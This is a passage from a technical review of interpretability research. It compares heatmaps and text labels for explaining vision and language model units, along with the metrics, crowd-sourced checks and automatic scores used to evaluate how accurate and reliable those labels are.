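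The other reason is that a rating can't be wrong, even if the volunteer who gives a set 5 out of 5 has misunderstood what the feature detects. The instructions show how a heatmap could correct such a mistake. In one example, the photographs suggest that the feature responds to black, but the heatmap doesn't cover all the black areas, so black can't be the answer. A prediction test would show how often people use heatmaps this way.

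### Do people choose the same words?

If a heatmap makes a concept obvious, two people who see it should give the concept roughly the same name. In *ConEx*, Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) measured this with 58 participants. The same question applies to single units, but the results bear on them only indirectly, because the method explains directions in a network's activations, each of which combines many units.

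Participants saw a photograph with one concept highlighted and five candidate concepts from the same class, such as parts of the same kind of bird. Each candidate appeared as a set of sample images. Participants chose the candidate that matched the highlighted region. They could pick up to three if they were unsure, or none. They also said which candidates they recognised and named those in one or two words. The study compared ConEx with two older methods, ACE and MCD.

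The researchers compared the names using word vectors, lists of numbers that tend to be similar for words with related meanings. A similarity of 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction.

| | ACE | MCD | ConEx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct matches | 58% | 34% | 72% |
| Concepts that participants recognised | 50% | 62% | 70% |
| Similarity of names for the same concept | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
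| Similarity of names for different concepts | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.28 |

The 0.52 is an average similarity between names, not the share of people who agreed. Even names for different concepts had some similarity, since they described things in the same class, so the difference between the last two rows is more informative. For ConEx it is 0.24, so the highlighted samples did lead people towards a shared name. For ACE and MCD it is only 0.07 and 0.08, so people naming the same concept chose words scarcely more alike than people naming different concepts.

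These figures also leave out the hardest cases, because participants named only the concepts they recognised. About 30% of the time, they didn't recognise even a ConEx concept. MILAN's annotators often disagreed too. Storing a single keyword hides this disagreement, which may matter to the next person who reads the label.

ConEx starts from phrases that a language model wrote, such as "yellow beak", and finds matching regions in the photographs. Elisha and colleagues' naming score compares the names that participants gave with one another, although they could have compared them with these phrases. The score therefore measures whether the pictures suggest a common name, but not whether that name matches ConEx's original phrase.

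### Saliency maps of decisions

Each heatmap in these studies is for a feature or a concept. When a saliency map is for a decision instead, the viewer has to work out what the network relied on.

A heatmap can't help with that if it doesn't depend on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers and compared the maps before and after. This erased what the network had learned, so a useful map should have changed. Maps from some methods did, including Grad-CAM, which is still popular, but those from Guided Backpropagation hardly changed. In a second check, the researchers trained a network on randomly shuffled labels and again looked for a difference in the maps.

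The failures are easy to miss because the maps can look excellent. An edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all, also draws a neat outline of a bird. A viewer may think the network has found the bird when the method has only traced the edges in the photograph. A method can pass the checks and still produce an incorrect map, but one that fails them can't explain what the network learned in training.

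In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Been Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2018) asked whether people could tell from saliency maps what a network relied on. They trained networks on photographs with captions written into them, and varied how often the captions were wrong. They then tested the networks on photographs without captions to estimate whether each network relied more on the picture or on the caption. Fifty crowd workers looked at the saliency maps and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network.

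The workers identified the more important of the two 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right. Judging importance is much harder than noticing where a map is bright, because a map can highlight both a zebra and the word "zebra", and the viewer has to decide which mattered more across a whole class of photographs. A short statement that the network relies on captions would answer the question immediately, provided it was true.

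### Words, maps or both

People may accept a clear statement even when it's false. Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Fool Me Once?* with 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but weren't specialist radiologists. Each participant judged 80 X-rays. For each one, an AI system suggested a finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant rated it as not present, maybe present or definitely present. The researchers chose the cases so that the system was right on 70% of them.

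Each participant judged 20 X-rays with no explanation, 20 with a Grad-CAM saliency map, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both. Participants saw the four conditions in random order and believed that each used a different AI system, but all four used the same image classifier. A language component trained on sentences from radiology reports wrote the explanations, using both the image and the suggested finding. It therefore had to support the finding even when the finding was wrong.

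Three radiologists judged whether each suggestion was right and rated how much correct information its explanation contained. The two can differ, since a system may correctly suggest pneumonia but point to the wrong part of the lung, or describe the image sensibly but suggest the wrong finding. Kayser and colleagues divided the explanations into a better and a worse half. They call an explanation "insightful" if it was in the better half and the suggestion was right, or in the worse half and the suggestion was wrong. In the second case, the poor explanation gives the reader a chance to notice the error.

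Across all cases, the four conditions didn't differ significantly in accuracy. The differences appeared when the researchers separated the cases:

| Cases | Comparison | Difference in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion wrong | text, compared with map | −6.2 |
| Suggestion wrong | text, compared with both | −7.3 |
| Suggestion right, explanation poor | text, compared with map | +6.6 |
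| Suggestion right, explanation poor | text, compared with both | +5.7 |
| Explanation insightful | both, compared with none | +6.3 |
| Explanation insightful | both, compared with text | +7.1 |
| Explanation insightful | both, compared with map | +4.5 |

The results in the first four rows all arise because text made people more likely to agree with the system, whether or not it was right. They agreed 67.3% of the time with text, compared with an average of 63.8% in the other conditions. When the suggestion was wrong but the explanation was comparatively good, they were 10.1% more likely to agree than with no explanation. Extra agreement helps when the system is right and hurts when it's wrong, so large effects can cancel out in the overall average.

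The last three rows support using text and maps together, but the combination did best only in the insightful cases, not in the study as a whole. A doctor can't know in advance whether an explanation is insightful, because that depends on whether the suggestion is right, which is what she is trying to find out. When the quality of the explanation didn't match that of the suggestion, accuracy fell by 4.9 points with maps and by 3.9 points with both, although the second drop was not quite statistically significant. The differences in the table are also not corrected for multiple comparisons, so those of four to seven points with a p-value just under 0.05 may shrink or disappear in another study.

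Participants still preferred the text, ranking it first on average, followed by the combination, no explanation and, last, the saliency map. They also judged the system with maps to be 17% less accurate than the one with text, though the two were equally accurate. Preference is therefore a poor measure of what people get from an explanation, which is another reason to be careful with ratings like those in the *FaCT* study.

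Text wasn't quicker to use either. Participants took 36.0 seconds per X-ray with no explanation, 39.6 with a heatmap, 42.8 with text and 43.1 with both. A single keyword would take less time to read than a sentence about a lung, but the study doesn't support the idea that words save time in general.

These findings are about explanations of decisions. A unit's label doesn't recommend anything, and its reader usually isn't deciding about a patient. It is also shorter than a sentence in a radiologist's style and may sound less persuasive. Most importantly, the X-ray text had to support a particular suggestion, whereas a labelling method doesn't have to justify the network's output. We therefore can't use the 7.3-point figure to estimate how often the label "grass" will mislead people.

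The way the error happens may carry over to unit labels. A fluent but false explanation gives readers little to check it against, and a picture beside it can expose the problem. Someone who reads "grass" and then sees an animal in every exemplar has a reason to doubt the label, though people may not notice the mismatch. In the X-ray study, the combination reliably helped people only when both the picture and the text contained useful clues.

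### The same unit, in words and in pictures

None of these experiments compares how well people predict the same units' activations from labels and from heatmaps, though that comparison is the most relevant to choosing between the two. *FaCT* comes close to having the materials for it, because Parchami-Araghi and colleagues also used CLIP-Dissect to label some of their features. They examined a photograph of basketball that the network had mistaken for volleyball, and six features that contributed to one answer or both.

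Some of the labels were good. A feature for balls was labeled "balls", and one for sports jerseys was labeled "jerseys". But a feature for people in sports shirts was labeled "rugby", and one for arms and legs was labeled "flexible". The researchers had picked each label as the best of the feature's top three words. Someone who saw only the word "flexible" might expect the unit to respond to gymnasts or hoses, while a few exemplars with the limbs highlighted would correct that mistake. The volunteers in the rating study saw the pictures without these labels, so we can't tell from their ratings how much worse they would have done with the words alone.

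The two-photograph test would suit this comparison well. One group could see a unit's label and another its exemplars with activation maps, and both could then choose between two photographs that differ in only one respect. For the grass unit, the pair might be an empty lawn and the same lawn with a sheep on it. People given the label "grass around animals" would know to choose the lawn with the sheep. People shown fifteen highlighted patches of green might well decide that the unit detects grass and have to guess, as would people given only the label "grass".

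## How accurately do labels describe what units respond to?

A label helps people predict a unit's activations only if it is accurate. Researchers usually check this by asking raters whether the label fits the exemplars, which measures recall but not precision, or how often inputs that fit the label activate the unit. Most concepts are rare in a real probing dataset, so a label can pass this check even if almost none of the inputs it describes activate the unit.

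### One unit and three labels

Suppose a probing dataset has 10,000 images, of which 1,000 show dogs. A unit has an activation of 1 on the 100 images of golden retrievers and 0 on all other images. Raters will accept the label "dog" because every exemplar shows one, and the label's recall is 100%. But its precision is 10%, because the unit is inactive on 900 of the 1,000 dog images.

Correlation takes both kinds of error into account. It compares the unit's activation on each image with a second number, which is 1 if the image contains the concept and 0 if it doesn't. A correlation of 1 means that the two always rise and fall together, and 0 means that there is no linear relation between them. For "dog", 1% of images both activate the unit and contain the concept, 1% activate the unit and 10% contain the concept, so

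correlation = (0.01 − 0.01 × 0.10) / √(0.01 × 0.99 × 0.10 × 0.90) = 0.30

A label can also be too narrow. If half of the golden retrievers are puppies, "golden retriever puppy" has perfect precision but misses 50 of the images that activate the unit.

| Label | Recall | Precision | Accuracy | Difference in means | IoU | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| golden retriever | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
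| dog | 1 | 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| golden retriever puppy | 0.50 | 1 | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

Accuracy is the share of images for which the label correctly predicts whether the unit is active. The difference in means is the average activation on images that contain the concept, minus the average on all other images. The puppy label gets a nearly perfect score on both. Accuracy is especially misleading here, because even "unicorn" would score 0.99. The unit is inactive on 9,900 images, none of which shows a unicorn, so the unicorn label predicts all of them correctly.

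### Testing the metrics

Oikarinen and colleagues systematically tested which metrics have these problems. They first showed that nearly all published evaluations compare the same two columns of numbers, one for the unit's activations and one for the presence of the concept. The studies differ in the source of the second column (annotators, crowd workers, a model, or the prompts given to an image generator) and in the formula that compares the columns.

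Oikarinen and colleagues then took labels known to fit their units and damaged them in two ways. The missing-labels test randomly deletes half of the entries that mark the concept as present, which imitates a label that is too narrow. The extra-labels test doubles the number of these entries by marking the concept as present in additional random inputs, which imitates a label that is too broad. A usable metric should give a lower score after either change. To pass, a metric's score had to drop by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for more than 90% of units. The researchers ran both tests on real units from vision and language models and on simulated units that match a concept perfectly.

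These are the shares of real units whose score dropped, for half of the 18 metrics:

| Metric | Missing-labels test | Extra-labels test |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% |
| Difference in means | 59.8% | 99.3% |
| Correlation, on top and random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% |
| Correlation, on all kinds of input | 99.4% | 99.9% |
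| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |

AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Only five metrics clearly passed: correlation, F1, IoU, cosine similarity (correlation without first subtracting the averages) and the area under the precision-recall curve.

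Most of the failures happen because concepts are rare. Doubling the entries for golden retrievers wrongly adds 100 images but lowers accuracy only from 1 to 0.99. The drop would be ten times smaller for a concept ten times as rare. Precision falls to 0.5 in both cases because it depends only on the images the label covers. For simulated units active on more than a tenth of inputs, every metric except recall could detect the extra entries. The problem is therefore worst for sparse autoencoder features, which are trained to be active very rarely.

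Correlation is misleading if researchers choose the inputs badly. OpenAI's method for scoring its explanations of GPT-2 neurons uses top-and-random sampling, in which half the inputs activate the unit strongly and the other half are random. For a unit that responds to golden retrievers, a sample of 25 golden retrievers and 25 random images would typically contain only two or three dogs of other breeds. The correlation for "dog" would be about 0.9 in this sample, but it is 0.30 across the whole dataset. Because golden retrievers are so overrepresented, the score behaves much like recall.

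Oikarinen and colleagues got essentially the same results when they repeated the extra-labels test with genuine broader categories, which are closer to real labelling mistakes than random additions are. For example, labelling golden retrievers "dog" adds 900 other dogs, not 900 arbitrary photographs. The test's pass mark is lenient, so failing is more informative about a metric than passing, which they describe as necessary but not sufficient.

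Another test checked whether each metric ranked correct labels above incorrect ones, using units whose correct labels were already known, such as those in a classifier's output layer. On a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0, correlation scored 0.88, F1 and IoU both scored 0.81, recall scored 0.67, and correlation with top-and-random sampling scored 0.66. Cosine similarity scored 0.87, but it's a riskier choice than correlation because it's very sensitive to a unit's average activation.

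### Asking people about more than the exemplars

Measuring correlation properly requires people to mark which inputs contain the concept, including the thousands that don't activate the unit. In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026) estimate that this costs about $600 per label for a dataset of 50,000 images, so testing labels for a few thousand units could cost about a million dollars. They reduced the cost enough to run such a test on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where each worker saw a label with fifteen images and selected those that contained the concept.

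They first reduced the number of images. A random sample of 180 images from the invented dataset would contain about two golden retrievers, too few for a useful estimate. Their program therefore uses SigLIP to estimate the probability that each image contains the concept. It favours images where both this probability and the unit's activation are far from their averages, since these affect the correlation most. It also selects some images at random, so that SigLIP's mistakes can't exclude an image altogether.

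This is called importance sampling. If the program was ten times as likely as random selection to pick an image, that image counts for only a tenth as much in the estimate. Without this correction, the estimate would have the same bias as top-and-random sampling. Importance sampling needs about a thirteenth as many images as random selection.

The workers' mistakes were the other problem. In a trial with ten ResNet-50 units and images whose correct labels were already known, about 23% of the workers' answers were wrong. (An earlier version of the study, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, had estimated 13% from five units, so the rate isn't very stable.)

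When a concept is rare, an error rate of 23% produces far more false positives than correct marks. If 100 of 10,000 images showed golden retrievers, one worker per image would correctly mark 77 of them, but would also mark about 2,277 of the other 9,900 images. The correct label, "golden retriever", would then have a correlation of about 0.13 with the unit. A majority vote among three workers would still be wrong about 13% of the time and produce around 1,300 false positives.

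*Beyond Top Activations* instead uses Bayes' rule to combine the votes with the prior probability that the concept is present. Each "yes" multiplies the odds by 0.77/0.23, or about 3.3, and each "no" divides them by the same amount. If the prior is 5%, a value the study uses, two "yes" votes and one "no" raise the probability to only 15%, whereas a majority vote would treat the concept as present. Three "yes" votes raise the probability to 66%. The prior can also come from SigLIP. If SigLIP puts the probability at 60%, the same two-to-one vote raises it to 83%.

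This cuts the number of ratings needed by a factor of about three, and the two techniques together cut the cost about fortyfold. The full study tested 1,000 labels, from five methods applied to 100 units in each of two networks. It used three ratings on each of 180 images per label and cost $2,160 instead of roughly $90,000.

Checking costs $2.16 per label, which can still be more than the label cost to produce. Even MAIA's labels cost only about $65 for the 100 units in one network and $116 for those in the other.

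Some of the disagreement among workers came from the workers themselves. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement, they scored 0.40 in the trial, while three of the researchers scored 0.77 on some of the same material. Agreement among workers was lower in the full study, at 0.27 for one network and 0.19 for the other, probably in part because many of the labels were vague, such as MAIA's "Undetermined Selectivity", which is hard to check against a photograph.

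### How the labelling methods compare

The study tested five methods on late layers of ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B-16, both trained to classify ImageNet photographs. Four are described above: CLIP-Dissect, Describe-and-Dissect, MAIA, and Oikarinen and Weng's Linear Explanations, which the study limited to one concept per unit. The fifth, INVERT, uses class names from a labelled dataset. The scores below are average correlations. In the columns marked "flat prior", every image starts with the same probability of containing the concept.

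| Method | ResNet-50, SigLIP prior | ResNet-50, flat prior | ViT-B-16, SigLIP prior | ViT-B-16, flat prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| INVERT | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| MAIA | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.06 |

Linear Explanations came first in every column. *Beyond Top Activations* attributes this to the method's design, the only one of the five meant to explain a unit's whole range of activations. MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect, which rely on large language models, concentrate on inputs that activate the unit strongly, so their labels tend to be too specific. Their labels also vary more in quality.

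The lead of Linear Explanations may be overstated. Oikarinen and Weng invented the method and took part in this study, though they also invented CLIP-Dissect. The version tested chooses its concepts with a SigLIP model, and another SigLIP model supplies the prior in two of the columns, so mistakes the two models share could raise its score. Without that prior, the lead over CLIP-Dissect is not statistically significant for either network and nearly disappears for ViT-B-16, but the lead over MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect remains significant for both networks.

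The comparison also used old language models. MAIA used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and Describe-and-Dissect used Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters. Newer models could write better labels, though Describe-and-Dissect would still rely on the strongest exemplars.

All of the scores are low. The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in activations that a straight-line prediction from the label explains, so even a score of 0.25 means the label explains only about 6%. By comparison, "dog" scored 0.30 for the golden retriever unit. This comparison is a little unfair to the real labels, because real activations vary continuously and the presence or absence of a concept can't explain all of that variation.

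Part of the problem is that each label could contain only one concept. Replacing the workers with SigLIP also let the researchers test longer explanations cheaply. On ResNet-50, Linear Explanations scored 0.24 with one concept and 0.38 when it could combine several. On ViT-B-16, its score rose from 0.30 to 0.35.

Weak labels can still be useful for finding units. In another experiment, the researchers took the name of a class that ResNet-50 hadn't been trained to recognise, found the unit whose label was closest in meaning, and tested how well that unit's activation alone identified the class. For the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, the average AUC was 0.79 with Linear Explanations, 0.76 with CLIP-Dissect and 0.70 with Describe-and-Dissect, where 0.5 is chance. Large differences in correlation therefore corresponded to fairly small differences in usefulness, at least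 for this task.

### Making new inputs to test a label

A researcher can also test a label by using it to create new inputs. CoSy, a benchmark by Kopf and colleagues (2024), uses an image generator to make pictures of the labelled concept, then compares the unit's activations on these pictures and on ordinary control images. It measures the difference in mean activation and a version of AUC, which here is the chance that a generated picture activates the unit more than a control image does.

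Like the last step of Describe-and-Dissect, this test can detect a label that is too broad but not one that is too narrow. Generated pictures of golden retrievers and of golden retriever puppies would all activate the golden retriever unit. If the 10,000 images from the example served as controls, only 1% would activate it, so both labels would have an AUC of 0.995, counting ties as half. The test can also miss a label that is too broad, since "dog" would pass if the generator mostly drew golden retrievers when asked for a dog.

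Oikarinen and colleagues argue that this limitation applies to tests with generated inputs in general. The prompts show which generated images should contain the concept, but nobody has marked the control images that also contain it. Because some positive examples are always unmarked, these tests are limited to metrics that fail the missing-labels test. They are more useful alongside a check on natural images, which can find activating inputs that the label doesn't cover.

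Generated pictures of a concept differ from the controls in many other ways. For instance, pictures of golden retrievers may contain more lawns and tennis balls. Klotz and colleagues (2026) address this with pairs of images that differ in only one attribute. A pair might show the same dog in the same pose, once with a golden coat and once with a black one. If only the first activates the unit, coat colour matters, and "golden retriever" may be a less accurate label than it seemed. However, each pair tests only one attribute, so somebody must first think of testing coat colour.

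### GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 XL

Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4's explanations of neurons in GPT-2 XL by observation and by intervention. In the observational test, they used generated sentences and found the errors in the label "days of the week". Such errors were common even among the explanations with the highest automatic scores.

Oikarinen and colleagues attribute this contrast to the scoring methods. The automatic scores came from top-and-random sampling, which rewards overly broad labels, while Huang and colleagues used F1, which penalises them. Anthropic's later studies of sparse autoencoder features kept the same kind of sampling but compared the rank order of the activations instead of their sizes. In the test on units with known labels, the rank-based metric scored 0.34, about half as high as the one it replaced.

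The intervention tested the stronger claim that the network uses the unit to represent the labelled concept. Huang and colleagues ran the network on two inputs, copied the unit's activation from one run into the other, and checked whether the output changed as it should if the claim were true. For example, if a unit represents the day of the week, replacing its activation in a sentence about Monday with its activation from a sentence about Friday should shift the output towards Friday. Copying the activations had little or no such effect.

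Despite that result, the labels may still be right about what activates the units. A network may spread information about days across many neurons, so changing one of them would do little even if it responded perfectly to days. But a researcher who plans to change a model's behaviour by adjusting the units with a certain label needs those units to affect how the model handles the labelled concept, and here they mostly didn't.

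### Which units have good labels?

A low score can mean that the label is poor or that no short label would fit the unit. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, point out that the usual way of scoring sparse autoencoder features makes it hard to tell which is true. An understandable feature can look uninterpretable if either the model that writes the explanation or the model that predicts activations from it fails.

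The best-labelled units in the crowd study were object detectors in a late layer of ViT-B-16. Several had correlations above 0.5, including one that seems to activate only on Alpine ibexes and mountain goats. No unit in ResNet-50 scored very high. Its units tend to be active on more images and to be polysemantic, like one that responds to both trains and invertebrates. Units that respond to a quality found across many scenes can also be hard to label, although an agent sometimes succeeds. MAIA's "Vibrant Green Elements in Nature" was the best label for one such unit.

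Both of these layers are near the output, where units are more likely to detect whole objects, so the study doesn't show how accurate labels are for units in early layers, which detect edges and textures. Network Dissection might do better there, because Broden has labels for textures and materials. Methods that rely on exemplars might also do better on sparse autoencoder features, which are less polysemantic than neurons. The researchers suggest both possibilities but tested neither.

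The study also didn't recruit experts, so it may favour simple labels over ones that require specialist knowledge. Its estimates are less reliable for concepts that SigLIP can't recognise. In a simulation with perfect raters and 180 images per unit, the estimated correlation was off by 9% on average for the concepts SigLIP recognised best, and by 27% for those it recognised little better than chance.

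## Can labels for a whole network be checked cheaply?

Crowd workers can check a label for $2.16, which is affordable for a thousand units, but sparse autoencoders for language models can have millions of features. A language model can run a similar check for less than a cent, so the case for labelling a whole network depends on how reliable the cheaper check is.

### Making, checking and reading

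Somebody has to pay for each label up to three times:

cost per unit = making + checking + reading

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of labeling a million sparse autoencoder features at $200. Llama 3.1 70B writes each label after seeing 40 passages, of 32 tokens each, that activate the feature. Checking 100,000 labels with detection, an automatic test explained below, costs an estimated $588 if the same model judges 100 passages per label.

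There is no published price for this reading, so the table assumes a reader who earns $30 an hour and spends 5 seconds on a label, or 30 seconds on a unit's exemplars with the active parts highlighted. It also assumes that costs grow in proportion to the number of units. It leaves out the cost of running the network on the probing dataset, because both labels and exemplars require it. The crowd price comes from units in image classifiers and may be too low for text, because reading a passage takes longer than looking at a photograph.

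| Cost | Per unit | 1,000 units | 1,000,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a label with a language model | $0.0002 | $0.20 | $200 |
| Checking it by detection | $0.0059 | $5.88 | $5,880 |
| Checking it with crowd workers | $2.16 | $2,160 | $2,160,000 |
| Reading the label | $0.04 | $42 | $42,000 |
| Looking at the exemplars instead | $0.25 | $250 | $250,000 |

A small research group could do all of this for a thousand units. For a million, reading the labels would take about 1,400 hours and looking at the exemplars about 8,300. Labels save the most money when a language model makes and checks them and a program searches them, so that people don't have to read most of them. This would cost about $6,100 in total, compared with $250,000 for looking at every unit.

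With crowd workers doing the checking, the comparison reverses, and a million labels cost almost nine times as much as looking at all the exemplars. This doesn't depend much on the assumed 30 seconds, because $2.16 buys more than four minutes of the reader's time. (The reader who looks only at exemplars does get less for the money, since exemplars don't test precision.)

A cheaper option is to pay crowd workers $2,160 to check a random sample of 1,000 of the million labels. This would estimate the share of good labels to within about three percentage points. But it wouldn't identify which of the other 999,000 are wrong, and anyone using a particular unit's label needs to know whether that label is right. At this scale, only an automatic score is cheap enough to use on every label.

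### Three automatic scores

EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that activates on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" would be too broad, because it fits both of these test passages: "please don't stop now", which activates the feature, and "our bus stop moved", which doesn't.

In simulation, OpenAI's method for GPT-2, a model predicts a unit's activations from its label, and the predictions are then correlated with the real activations. If each word is one token, the real activations might be 0, 0, 8, 0 for the first passage and 0, 0, 0, 0 for the second. If the model predicts 0, 0, 10, 0 for both, the correlation across all eight tokens is 0.65. For the first passage alone, it would be 1.

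In detection, the model predicts only whether a whole passage activates the feature. The usual score is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of activating passages and the share of inactive passages that the model classifies correctly. Guessing gives 0.5. With the label "the word 'stop'", the model predicts that both passages activate the feature, so it also scores (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5. But if the inactive passages came from random text, hardly any would contain "stop", and this label would score close to 1. For a harder test, EleutherAI has also taken the inactive passages from text that activates similar features.

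In fuzzing, a model sees a passage with some words marked and judges whether the marks fit the label. It should accept "please don't «stop» now" and reject "please «don't» stop now". The model can get both right with only the broad label. Fuzzing is better at catching a label that describes the right passages but the wrong words, such as "refusing to give up". Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one kind of score because each can miss errors that another would catch.

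Detection and fuzzing were developed partly because simulation is expensive. At 100 passages per feature, checking a million labels with Llama would cost $5,880 by detection, $6,760 by fuzzing and about $36,000 by simulation. The simulation estimate depends on access to the probabilities that the model assigns to the tokens in its prompt, which the providers of leading closed models don't offer. Without that access, the model has to predict one token at a time, and simulation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet would cost about $2.2 million, slightly more than the crowd workers would cost.

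These scores agree fairly well with human judgment. Paulo and colleagues asked people to rate how well the labels of 81 features fitted individual passages. The rank correlation with their ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. This is encouraging, but the task resembles the usual comparison of a label with its exemplars, so people and the model could both rate an overly broad label highly. EleutherAI also noticed in 2024 that its scoring model was very bad at rejecting wrongly marked passages, even though the wrong marks were on random tokens and should have been easy to spot.

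### Scores that change between draws

An individual label's score is useful only if a second test would give about the same result. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* on sparse autoencoder features from two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They used simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. Purity is high when the passages that activate a feature most strongly also best express its label.

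They scored the same features repeatedly while changing one part of the procedure at a time. They changed the probing dataset (two collections of general text, Wikipedia or computer code), the random draw of activating passages, the model that writes the label, or the label's wording. For each change, they calculated a reliability coefficient:

reliability = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within a feature)

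It is 1 if every feature keeps its score, and 0 if two scores for the same feature are no more alike than scores for two different features. Estimates can fall slightly below 0. The study follows the convention that values under 0.5 are poor and values of at least 0.75 are good.

| What changed | Model | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probing dataset | Pythia | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
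| | Apertus | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Random draw | Pythia | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| | Apertus | −0.05 | 0.07 | 0.16 | −0.08 |
| Labelling model | Pythia | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| | Apertus | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Wording | Pythia | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.65 |
| | Apertus | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.85 |

Rewording a label hardly affects its simulation or detection score, as one would hope. Fuzzing is the exception, which is awkward because it agreed best with people in the earlier test. The results for the random draw are the most damaging. A low value for the probing dataset can have an innocent explanation, since a feature for programming syntax may really behave differently on Wikipedia. But two random draws from the same dataset differ only by luck. (The innocent explanation also struggles with the two collections of general text, the Pile and C4, because scores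 were unstable between those as well.)

Averages hide most of the variation in individual features' scores. On Pythia, the mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across all four datasets, while the scores of individual features rose and fell. For every metric except fuzzing, the ten highest-scoring features in one draw overlapped with the top ten in another about as much as chance would predict, or less. With roughly 250 features per experiment, two randomly chosen sets of ten share 0.4 features on average. A researcher who picks the ten "most interpretable" features for closer study is therefore selecting them mostly by chance.

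The study also compared three autoencoder designs. The choice of design accounted for less than 7% of the variance in simulation scores on Pythia, while the random draw alone accounted for 59%. Design had its largest share, 11%, in detection scores on Apertus, where the choice of dataset accounted for 50%. For every metric on both models, the four procedural choices together accounted for more of the variance than the design did. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that two papers' scores may differ because of their procedures and not their autoencoders.

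That conclusion is fair for papers that use different procedures, but the percentages make comparisons within one study look less reliable than they are. Random sampling variation affects each feature separately, so it largely averages out over hundreds of features, while a real difference between two designs remains. The experiments also used only one scoring model, one layer per network and at most 267 features per condition, and the study describes its variance estimates as approximate.

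The obvious remedy is to average several draws. If the errors are independent, the reliability of an average of *n* draws is

*nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

where *r* is the reliability of one draw. Detection on Pythia, with *r* = 0.18, would need 14 draws to reach 0.75, and detection on Apertus, with *r* = 0.07, would need 40. If each draw cost as much as the detection test in the cost table, checking a million labels would cost $82,000 or $235,000 instead of $5,880. Larger draws should be more reliable to begin with, so the real increase may be smaller. Still, the upper figure is close to the $250,000 for having a person look at every unit's exemplars.

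### High scores without the label

A score should also depend on the label. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing results from Neuronpedia, a public website that collects labels and activations for language model features. The main sample has 500 randomly chosen features of GPT-2 small and 1,001 scoring runs, nearly all by Gemini 2.0 Flash or Llama 3.1 70B. A typical run has twenty passages that activate the feature and five that don't.

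Neuronpedia cut the activating passages to 17 tokens, and in 91.3% of cases the strongest activation is on the middle token, the ninth. The correct marks therefore nearly always include the ninth token, while the marks a program placed in the inactive passages almost never do. A rule that ignores the label and accepts a passage if its ninth token is marked reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had the labels. Another rule, which counts the marks, reached 0.969, because inactive passages have 3.6 marks on average and activating ones have 1.9.

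The first rule's score is uncertain because Neuronpedia didn't store which tokens had marks. Chen reconstructed the marks from the program's code and had to infer which version was in use. If the marks in the inactive passages were instead at random positions, the first rule would score 0.880, and its advantage over the language models would no longer be statistically significant. The counting rule's score is more certain because it doesn't depend on those positions.

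The language models may not have used either shortcut. In a smaller sample, only 16 passages per model could distinguish the first rule from the right answer. Each model accepted at least nine of the eleven activating passages with an unmarked centre and rejected all five inactive passages with a marked centre. These results aren't what one would expect from models following the first rule, but 16 passages are too few to settle the matter. Even so, a score of 0.838 doesn't show on its own that the label helped, since a rule with no access to the label can score higher.

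Other collections of test data have similar flaws. OpenAI's published data for GPT-2 XL lists each neuron's five most strongly activating passages first. Without using the labels, one can predict activity throughout those five passages and nowhere else, and these predictions have a correlation of 0.227 with the real activations. GPT-4's predictions from the labels reached only 0.160, though GPT-4 didn't see the order and so couldn't have exploited it. Chen found that in the current version of EleutherAI's scoring program, the model that wrote each label had already seen ten of the fifty activating passages in the test.

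Test passages can be built without these shortcuts. For any rule that uses only the marks,

balanced accuracy ≤ ½(1 + *D*)

where *D* measures how differently the marks are distributed in activating and inactive passages, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. If a program gives the inactive passages marks drawn from the same distribution as the others, *D* is 0 and no such rule can beat guessing. Chen derived this remedy but didn't build the passages.

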